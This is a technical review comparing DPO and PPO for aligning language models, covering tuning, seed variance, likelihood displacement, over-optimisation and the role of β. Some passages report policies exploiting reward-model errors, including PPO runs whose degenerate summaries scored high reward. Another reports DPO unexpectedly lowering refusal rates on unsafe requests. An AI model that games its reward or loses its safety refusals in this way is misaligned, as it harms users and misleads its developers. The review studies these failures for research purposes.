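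Standard DPO failed on CodeContests despite its simple loss. After one pass through correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved nothing. PPO beat the previous best result of 16.4%, set by DeepMind's larger AlphaCode model. Xu and colleagues connect DPO's failures to a mismatch between the preference data and the model's own output, and use a small counterexample to show that DPO can favour responses missing from the data.

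### Whether the tuning was equal

Xu and colleagues gave PPO more attention than DPO in their comparison. In their main DPO runs, they fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 1e-6, tried several batch sizes, and reported the best result. They tested other values of β separately on dialogue and APPS, but not on CodeContests.

The learning rate is a more serious concern because it was twice the rate in the Zephyr recipe, and the Tülu 2 team had already described a low rate as necessary for stable DPO. A lower rate is an obvious thing to try when a DPO run produces gibberish. Without that test, the 0.0% score shows that DPO can collapse at an ordinary setting, but not that it must fail on competition code.

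PPO also trained for longer than DPO, with five passes over the dialogue data and 16 over the code problems. DPO made two passes over the dialogue data and one over the code problems, where Xu and colleagues had seen it get worse. They kept the PPO version that scored highest on validation data but describe no similar selection for DPO.

The PPO runs used largely the same settings on every task, including a β of 0.1 and a batch size of 512, so PPO's good results did not depend on a separate search for each dataset. But the effort that went into finding a good version of each method was unequal.

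### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly. In pilot runs on two datasets, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO. For PPO, they tried four values of β, several batch sizes and different training lengths. They then applied both methods to Tülu 2 13B, starting from the same SFT model and using the same preference pairs. The scores below are averages over six kinds of ability, including reasoning, coding and safety. The SFT model scored 56.8.

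| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. This difference is statistically significant, but going from the worst of these datasets to the best raised the score by 6.3 points with either method, about nine times as much. The Chatbot Arena dataset was about a third the size of the others. Across all 14 datasets on which Ivison and colleagues tried DPO, its scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

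The results behind the average also varied by ability. PPO did better than DPO in coding by 2.9 points, safety by 2.3 and reasoning by 1.3, but worse in truthfulness by 2.5. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO did better in coding, but by a far larger margin. The models and tests differ too much to say how much of the difference in margins comes from better tuning of DPO.

PPO also took much longer than DPO. On UltraFeedback, training the reward model took about ten hours and PPO then took three days, while DPO took nine hours. A team with a fixed budget could use the time saved with DPO to try several DPO settings or to collect better data.

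PPO still showed signs of being delicate in the same experiments. Making more than one pass over the prompts did not improve results and sometimes made training collapse entirely. Taking several passes over each batch of responses also destabilised training. Lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, although a 70-billion-parameter one tolerated lower values better.

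A run on Llama 3 8B failed more severely. With the large reward model, PPO averaged 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO and 61.3 for SFT. When Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the training prompts with mathematics and coding questions, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The Llama 2 model had lost only 0.4 points after the same kind of change. The Llama 3 result may have been one unlucky run, but it shows that a recipe that works on one model can fail on another.

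### Whether needing fixes is itself sensitivity

If PPO works only after several corrections, it is sensitive to implementation, even if the failed runs were badly implemented. Zheng and colleagues themselves describe PPO as sensitive to its settings. A developer choosing a method has to consider the risk of getting a detail wrong, especially when the reward and loss curves may not reveal the mistake.

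A software library can turn off dropout, handle the end token correctly and normalise advantages for all its users, so these details need not make PPO hard to use today, even though they made it hard to reproduce in 2023. Settings such as β, the batch size and the number of passes are a more lasting burden if they need adjusting for each model and dataset.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that PPO can work with little tuning. They used a single learning rate of 3e-6 for SFT, the reward model and PPO, at three model sizes, without searching for a better one. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But they worked on one well-studied task with short outputs, and most of their other settings came from OpenAI's earlier work on that task.

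The successful recipes also differ from one another. Ivison and colleagues compared their code with four other open implementations and found that advantage normalisation was the only one of eight optional details that all five used. They did not normalise rewards and had no trouble, whereas PPO-max includes reward normalisation. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses, which Ivison and colleagues found destabilising. "Implemented well" therefore covers several recipes, each tested on particular models and data.

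The evidence supports the claim that PPO can be stable when it is implemented well, but it doesn't show that PPO is as easy to make stable as DPO. DPO also needed a training recipe, but it has fewer parts that can go wrong.

### Variation between seeds

Huang and colleagues trained their whole PPO pipeline with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. Two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters failed badly. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy began to run words together without spaces. The researchers report no such failures among the eight runs at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

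The two failed runs earned higher rewards than the others even after the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model must have scored the strange summaries high enough to more than offset the penalty. In this case PPO optimized its objective successfully, and the failure came from the objective itself.

The small reward model is the most likely cause. It agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. But the four small reward models were almost equally accurate on human preferences (62.8% ± 0.2 points), and only two of the PPO runs collapsed. A developer who trained only one model could have concluded either that PPO works at this size or that it doesn't. Since each seed also affected SFT and the reward model, the variation can't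 be attributed to PPO alone.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO with four seeds at each size, but they measured how accurately the DPO models ranked pairs of summaries, not how often a judge preferred the models' own summaries, so the results don't settle which method is more repeatable. At every size, DPO ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the separate reward model did. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues report how their results vary between seeds, so the smaller differences they found, such as the 0.1-point gap on the Anthropic conversations, could easily change in a second run.

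### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still disagree about whether PPO is stable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes it as stable because of its clipping and KL penalties. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call it "notoriously unstable". Both descriptions can be fair, because PPO is more stable than reinforcement learning without clipping or KL penalties but harder to run than DPO.

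In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B separately with DPO and PPO and collected each finished model's responses to a set of prompts. They then measured whether each training update had made those final responses more likely, using the dot product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the responses' negative log-probability. A positive value means that the update moved the model towards its eventual behaviour.

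The value stayed positive throughout DPO training. PPO's updates were mostly unrelated to the final responses, and some pointed slightly away from them, as one would expect from a method that explores. DPO is thus more stable in the sense that it moves steadily in one direction. But the test compares a model with its own later behaviour, so a run that moved steadily towards bad responses would also look stable.

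In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add PPO-style clipping to the DPO loss, which has no equivalent protection. They report that KL divergence grows much more slowly over repeated passes through the data. They tested small models, of up to about 1 billion parameters, and compared their method with DPO and two related methods, but not with PPO. They also describe PPO-based training as unstable, and attribute this partly to errors in the reward model and sensitivity to how the value network is initialized.

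GRPO removes the value network, but developers have kept modifying it to make training more stable. Liu and colleagues list three successors that change how clipping works: DAPO uses different limits for increases and decreases in probability, GSPO computes the ratio for a whole response instead of each token, and DCPO adjusts the limits token by token. These methods normally train on problems with checkable answers, so their success there is weak evidence of whether they would be more stable than DPO on human preference data.

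## The case that DPO's loss can look steady while the model gets worse

DPO's critics accept that its loss usually falls smoothly, but they object that it can keep falling while the model's answers get worse. Someone reading the logs may therefore see no problem until they test the model.

### A loss that fixes only a difference

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin Δ. A margin of 10 can come from the chosen response's log-probability rising by 3 and the rejected one's falling by 7, or from the two falling by 5 and 15. The loss is the same in both cases, even though the chosen response becomes about 150 times less likely in the second. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost.

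Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that can give only three responses. The data contain a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ half the probability each and never gives y₃. Let a and b be the trained policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂. The reference terms cancel, so Δ = log(a/b) and

loss = −log σ( β log(a/b) ) = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss goes to zero as b goes to zero, whatever the value of a. The probability of y₃ doesn't appear in the formula.

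| | y₁ (chosen) | y₂ (rejected) | y₃ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't reach the middle policy, because the optimum of the shared objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can reach from a given dataset are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

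The example depends on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, which real language models never do. If the probability were one in a million, a reward model that scored y₃ about 1.5 points above y₁ would fit the single comparison as well as any other reward model, and at β = 0.1 it would lead PPO to favour y₃ by nine to one too. The two methods would still train differently, because PPO samples y₃ once it becomes common, and the KL penalty then counts against it, whereas DPO never computes the probability of y₃.

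Xu and colleagues also ran both methods on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) proves that with such sparse data, the loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which assign probability to responses outside the data. In the paper's smallest example, one judge prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. The loss is lowest whenever the policy treats the two equally, whether it gives each a probability of 50% or gives nearly all the probability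 to y₃, a response outside the data.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the objective. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty version of the shared objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The penalty on a response depends on t × log t, where t is its probability divided by its reference probability. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so a policy can reduce its penalty by making the responses in the data less likely. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, every optimum of the faulty objective cuts them to 37% of their reference probability or less. The proof shows that both objectives lead to the same loss, but it doesn't show which optimum a training run will approach.

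### Where the lost probability goes

The chosen response can become less likely as DPO's loss falls, but it doesn't have to. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study why this happens so often. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than before training, even though the loss has fallen. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

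Their simplest experiment used statements to which a model replies with a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". For each of ten prompts, they ran one pass of SFT on the preferred token, then ran DPO on that prompt alone. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to a low of 0.03. This was harmless, because variants such as "yes" gained instead. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

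This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state, a list of numbers, by that token's vector. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number for agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1. A step of that size changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, which lowers the loss, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

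With longer responses, the model's internal states along the two texts also matter. Razin and colleagues add up these states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They call the result the CHES score, and a high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, while in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

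Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when researchers used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Although the loss fell throughout training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on test prompts were similar.

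This need not happen in every DPO run. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, where many answers are acceptable and DPO has a good record. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning.

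*DPO-Shift* (2025) confirms that chosen responses lose probability, on test data as well as training data, and like earlier work attributes this to pairs whose two responses are too similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single training step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the current policy implies. A response that appears in no pair provides no signal to raise or lower its probability.

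### When every label agrees

The target margin logit(p)/β is finite only if judges sometimes disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response wins every time, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero for any β, whether 0.1 or 10.

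A few judges can all prefer the same response even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer it, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it about half the time. The correct target at β = 0.1 would be 14 nats, but the target computed from those three labels is infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with a policy that chooses among three responses. The data contained each comparison once, with y_a beating both others and y_b beating y_c. They trained for 18,000 steps at several strengths of regularisation, with ten seeds each. DPO always ended up giving y_a all the probability. Conversely, DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. They expect this problem to be more common in practice, because many responses in a small dataset appear only once.

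Reward models have the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that PPO suffers less because reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, so they learn a finite reward gap, and β can then limit the optimal margin. With a learned gap of 3, the optimal margin is 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3 nats at β = 1. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

β still has an effect in a DPO run of ordinary length. Reducing a pair's loss to 0.01 takes a margin of 46 nats at β = 0.1 but only 4.6 at β = 1, and the updates shrink as the margin grows. The argument is about where training would end if it continued. It implies that limiting the number of training steps helps keep the model close to the reference model, which β is supposed to do.

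Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = ( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01, even if all the labels agree, and its loss rises again if the margin overshoots the target. If the reference model rates two responses equally, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one 62% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it 100% at both values.

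IPO bounds the margin, but its loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Its inventors prove that its solution is unique if the data cover every response the policy can give, and they show that it isn't unique if one response is missing. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

### Quality that peaks and then falls

Researchers had measured over-optimisation under PPO before they looked for it in DPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and ran PPO against these. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose, peaked and fell. The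 large model's score closely followed

score = d × ( A − B log d ), where d = √KL

and A and B are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline.

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO avoids this problem, since it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β to allow different amounts of KL divergence. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

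With all three methods, lowering β let the policy move further from the reference model and at first raised its win rate, but beyond some KL divergence the win rate dropped. The runs with the lowest β values peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

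Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula from the PPO experiments also fitted their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO kept KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same setting, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no decline.

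The decline did not show up in the training statistics, which is the most important result for anyone monitoring a run. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had much relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Penalising long answers changed the shape of the win-rate curve, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

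Each win rate was measured on 256 prompts, so its margin of error is about six points, but the same rise and fall in win rate appeared across loss functions and model sizes, and again with Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic conversations. The models are small and old by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones may tolerate more training. The experiments also had no PPO run for comparison. Even so, they are good evidence that DPO can fail to maintain quality over a longer run, and that a developer won't see the decline in the loss.

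### The "3D-properties"

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) claim in *3D-Properties* that DPO inherently tends to go wrong as training continues. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

The argument starts from the gradients of the loss. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, π(y_l), is larger than the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability, π(y_w), by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 100. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (for β below 1) and the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. The two responses usually share many tokens, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the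 probability of the other.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because training changes a network's parameters, which act on log-probabilities, and the two gradients are equal and opposite with respect to those. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients are balanced, but a reward score corresponds to a log-probability in DPO, so in a like-for-like comparison both are balanced. They report in their own appendix that the effects on individual tokens are similar in size. The part of the explanation about shared tokens is more convincing, and it fits what Razin and colleagues found about similar pairs.

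A toy model with four prompts and ten responses showed the predicted pattern. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, and the two responses outside the data gained probability. But this took hundreds of passes over the same data, far more than a normal DPO run uses.

Yan and colleagues then used DPO to train the language model Baichuan2-33B on math problems, with preference pairs from four combinations of sources. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 3,072 test problems. Before DPO, 44.5% received full marks. The changes below are in average log-probability per token.

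| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| The dataset's solutions | The model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| The model itself | Another model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| The dataset's solutions | Another model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

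The probability of the rejected responses fell in every run, and it fell least in the best run, as the theory predicts. The chosen responses fit the theory poorly, because they lost probability only in the best run and gained it in the other three. So a fall in the chosen probability did not distinguish the bad runs from the good ones here. Differences of less than about 2.5 points could be chance.

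The same team compared DPO with training a separate reward model on the same general preference data. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose fairly steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. On a test that involved writing Chinese poems and slogans, PPO scored higher than DPO on six of seven measures, such as rhyme and tone pattern. These results favour PPO but don't show that the 3D-properties are the reason.

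### Why some fall is expected

DPO's defenders reply that the chosen responses should become somewhat less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model. For samples from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative if it has changed at all, even for the better.

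They checked this against quality in the summarisation runs. Win rates rose while the chosen responses lost a moderate amount of probability, then fell as they lost more, so how far the probability falls is more informative than whether it falls. The argument also explains why Yan and colleagues saw a fall when both responses came from the model itself. It doesn't make the loss of refusals harmless, because the responses that gained probability there were plainly worse.

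The word "displacement" can mislead. *ACPO* (2026) describes a model for images and text in which DPO's implicit reward for chosen responses, β × log(π/π_ref), rose early in training and later fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. The implicit reward starts at zero, so at +2 the chosen responses were still more likely than before training, and this isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The paper's comparison of DPO with two modified versions is more informative. All three ended with margins of about 27, but their implicit rewards for chosen responses were very different, which the margin alone couldn't show.

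### Whether PPO is better protected

PPO also exploits errors in its reward model, as Gao and colleagues' experiments and Huang and colleagues' two failed runs show, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. A rising reward is therefore no more reliable as a sign that the model is improving than a falling DPO loss.

The KL penalty offers less protection than its role in the objective suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the run early, but did not improve the true score at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on their settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised, because some methods move much further than others for the same gain. A DPO run that peaks at a lower KL divergence than a PPO run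 is therefore not necessarily more fragile.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify moving about 2.3 nats further. They confirmed the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, though they optimised the responses by selection and reweighting instead of PPO.

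PPO's advantage is that it generates responses as it trains, so a developer can have people or a second reward model rate them and stop training when quality drops. A DPO developer can run the same check, but has to pause training and generate responses from a saved checkpoint.

### Early stopping, a likelihood term and fresh data

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard defence against overfitting. It works only if the developer tracks a measure of quality other than the loss. In the summarisation runs with the loosest constraints, the best model appeared before the end of the first pass through the data.

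Adding an SFT term to the loss addresses displacement directly by rewarding a high probability for the chosen response. Yan and colleagues show that this term keeps pushing that probability up even when the rejected response's probability is close to zero. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in chosen probability with such a term, but it includes no comparison run without the term.

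Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. In their loss, SquaredPO, the effective β for a response rises as its probability falls, which counteracts further decline. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes and report less displacement and more resistance to over-optimisation than with DPO, along with competitive benchmark scores.

Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model. Standard DPO got full marks on 29.9% of the mathematics problems in the main test set, and both IPO and a version of DPO with a smaller β for rejected responses came within 0.2 percentage points of that. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li that compared 20 variants of DPO and found none that beat the original after correction for the number of comparisons.

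In Yan and colleagues' experiments, fresh responses from the model itself gave the best result, and they reduce the risk that training pushes the policy into unfamiliar text. But the pairs that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with unsafe requests were also fresh. Razin and colleagues fixed this by choosing which pairs to train on. When they kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate by more than it did on all the data with an added SFT term. Most of the pairs they discarded compared two refusals or two harmful answers.

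## What β does during training

In the summarisation runs that tested DPO for over-optimisation, the lowest values of β gave the largest KL divergences and the earliest declines in quality. This fits the usual account, in which a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model. But papers on DPO differ on whether lower or higher values of β produce stronger updates. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *β-DPO* that "lower values advocate for aggressive updates". He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values sharpen the decision boundary, "enforcing stronger updates".

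Other papers also disagree about whether a low or a high β leads to larger updates. *TrueBrief* (2026), on training small models to write faithful summaries, says that a lower β means more aggressive updates, and Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, agree that smaller values permit larger deviations. But Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, warn that a large β can cause "overly aggressive updates". Fu and Xue also say that the policy may stray too far from the reference model when β is large, although they describe β as the strength of the constraint that should prevent this.

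Each side is right about part of the process, because β in the DPO loss both sets how large the margin must become before a label counts as satisfied and multiplies the gradient.

### Two roles in one gradient

In the DPO gradient, each pair's contribution has the scale factor

β × σ(−βΔ)

which is how hard the pair pushes the margin upwards. The β inside σ determines when the push fades. It falls to about a tenth of its starting strength when βΔ reaches 3, so the margin needed is 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 300 nats at β = 0.01. The β in front scales the push at every margin. At the start of training Δ is zero and the push is exactly β/2.

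| Margin Δ | Push at β = 0.01 | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.000005 | about 0 |

Each preference pair's weight in the gradient starts out ten times as large with β = 0.1 as with β = 0.01. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 31 nats, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger weight. A larger β therefore gives each pair more weight early in training, but that weight fades sooner as the margin grows.

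β also affects how much weight each pair gets in the gradient. At β = 0.1, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 20 nats gets about seven times as much weight as one it ranks correctly by 20 nats. At β = 0.01, it gets only 1.2 times as much. Some of the pairs that seem wrongly ranked are actually mislabeled. This supports the claim in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, that a large β makes updates sharper but more sensitive to noisy labels, while a small β keeps updates active over a wider range of examples.

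Changing β has a different effect from multiplying the loss by a constant. He et al. prove that when each pair has its own β, no set of fixed weights on the pairs can reproduce the gradients throughout training. A fixed weight fails because, as the table shows, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the push by 10 at a margin of zero but multiplies it by more than 5 at a margin of 50.

### Runs with plain gradient descent

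Kruzhilov isolated the effect of the multiplier by training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, so if β makes the gradient ten times smaller, the step is also ten times smaller.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen model and have about 33 million parameters in total. The data were 36,299 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgments published by Nvidia. Each run made six passes over these pairs at a peak learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 24. The main comparison used four values of β, with results averaged over five seeds.

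The gradients at the first logged step were proportional to β, as the formula predicts. Dividing each gradient by its β gave the same number to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The policy trained with the smallest β barely left the reference model, although on the usual account it should have moved furthest.

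The order also depended on the length of training. The β = 0.002 run at first moved the policy less than the β = 0.01 run, and overtook it only after the third pass. Many DPO recipes use one to three passes, and someone who stopped there would have concluded that the larger β moves the policy further.

A finer sweep of 14 β values placed the peak between 0.0025 and 0.003, where KL divergence reached about 1.0 nat per token. Above that range, KL divergence fell as β rose, consistent with the usual account. It went from 0.84 at β = 0.005 to 0.07 at β = 0.075, so doubling β roughly halved it. Common values such as 0.01 and 0.1 lie above the peak, which may be why few people had noticed that KL divergence also falls when β is lowered past it.

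### Where training stops

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of when a pair stops having an effect. Suppose that a push smaller than some tolerance τ makes no practical difference, because noise between batches drowns it out or because the run ends first. The margin then stops growing when

β × σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), this means 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ. Solving for the margin gives

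Δ* = (1/β) × log( β/τ − 1 )

The formula has a positive solution only if β is greater than 2τ. Below that, the initial push of β/2 is smaller than τ, so the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, raising β has two opposing effects on the margin. The logarithm grows because the push starts further above the tolerance, but the factor 1/β shrinks because each label needs a smaller margin. The formula's maximum is at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ.

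The position of the measured peak implies a τ of about 0.0006. At that value, the formula gives no training at β = 0.001, a margin of about 464 nats at β = 0.0028, 275 nats at β = 0.01 and 51 nats at β = 0.1. The measurements follow the same pattern at a lower level:

| β | Margin from the formula (τ = 0.0006) | Measured average margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
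| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The measured averages are well below the formula's values because the formula gives an upper limit for a single pair, while real pairs vary widely. At β = 0.0025, the average margin on held-out pairs was 152 nats, but one pair in twenty exceeded about 700. The agreement in shape is weaker evidence than it looks because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep that the formula is meant to explain. A second estimate of τ, fitted to the shape of the whole curve, gave 0.00064 but used the same runs.

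The policy moved even at β = 0.0005, in the "dead zone". Kruzhilov suggests random variation between batches as a reason, but a simpler explanation would be that these runs were learning slowly rather than stuck. While βΔ is small, the average margin should grow by about β/2 times the sum of all the learning rates in the run (0.91) times the square of the margin's initial sensitivity to the parameters (about 250). That gives 28 nats at β = 0.001 and 14 nats at β = 0.0005, close to the measured margins of 28 and 16. More steps or a higher learning rate would probably have moved the policy further.

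The tolerance τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so in this model doubling the learning rate halves both τ and the β at which the peak occurs. The value 0.0025 applies to this model, dataset, optimiser and learning rate, and there is no reason to expect the peak in the same place elsewhere.

The table also shows that runs with similar margins can have different KL divergences. The sweep's run at β = 0.04 reached an average margin of 29 nats, almost the same as the run at β = 0.001, but its KL divergence was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the other run. This can happen because KL divergence depends on everything the policy might write, not just the two responses in each pair that determine the margin.

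### Why loss curves at different β can't be compared

The loss depends only on the product βΔ. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has separated the two responses by twice as much.

Comparing losses across a sweep can therefore be misleading. At β = 0.002, the average margin was 122 nats, and a pair with that margin has a loss of 0.58, not far below the starting value of 0.69. At β = 0.075, the average margin was only 22 nats, but a pair with that margin has a loss of 0.18. The second run's KL divergence was less than a tenth of the first run's, even though its lower loss makes it look as if it learned far more.

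Kruzhilov also produced pairs of runs with nearly identical losses by halving the learning rate when doubling β, which keeps their product constant. At first the margins grow at the same pace in both runs, so the run with the larger β has a larger βΔ and a lower loss. But that run also fits its preference labels sooner, so its updates shrink first and the other run catches up in βΔ.

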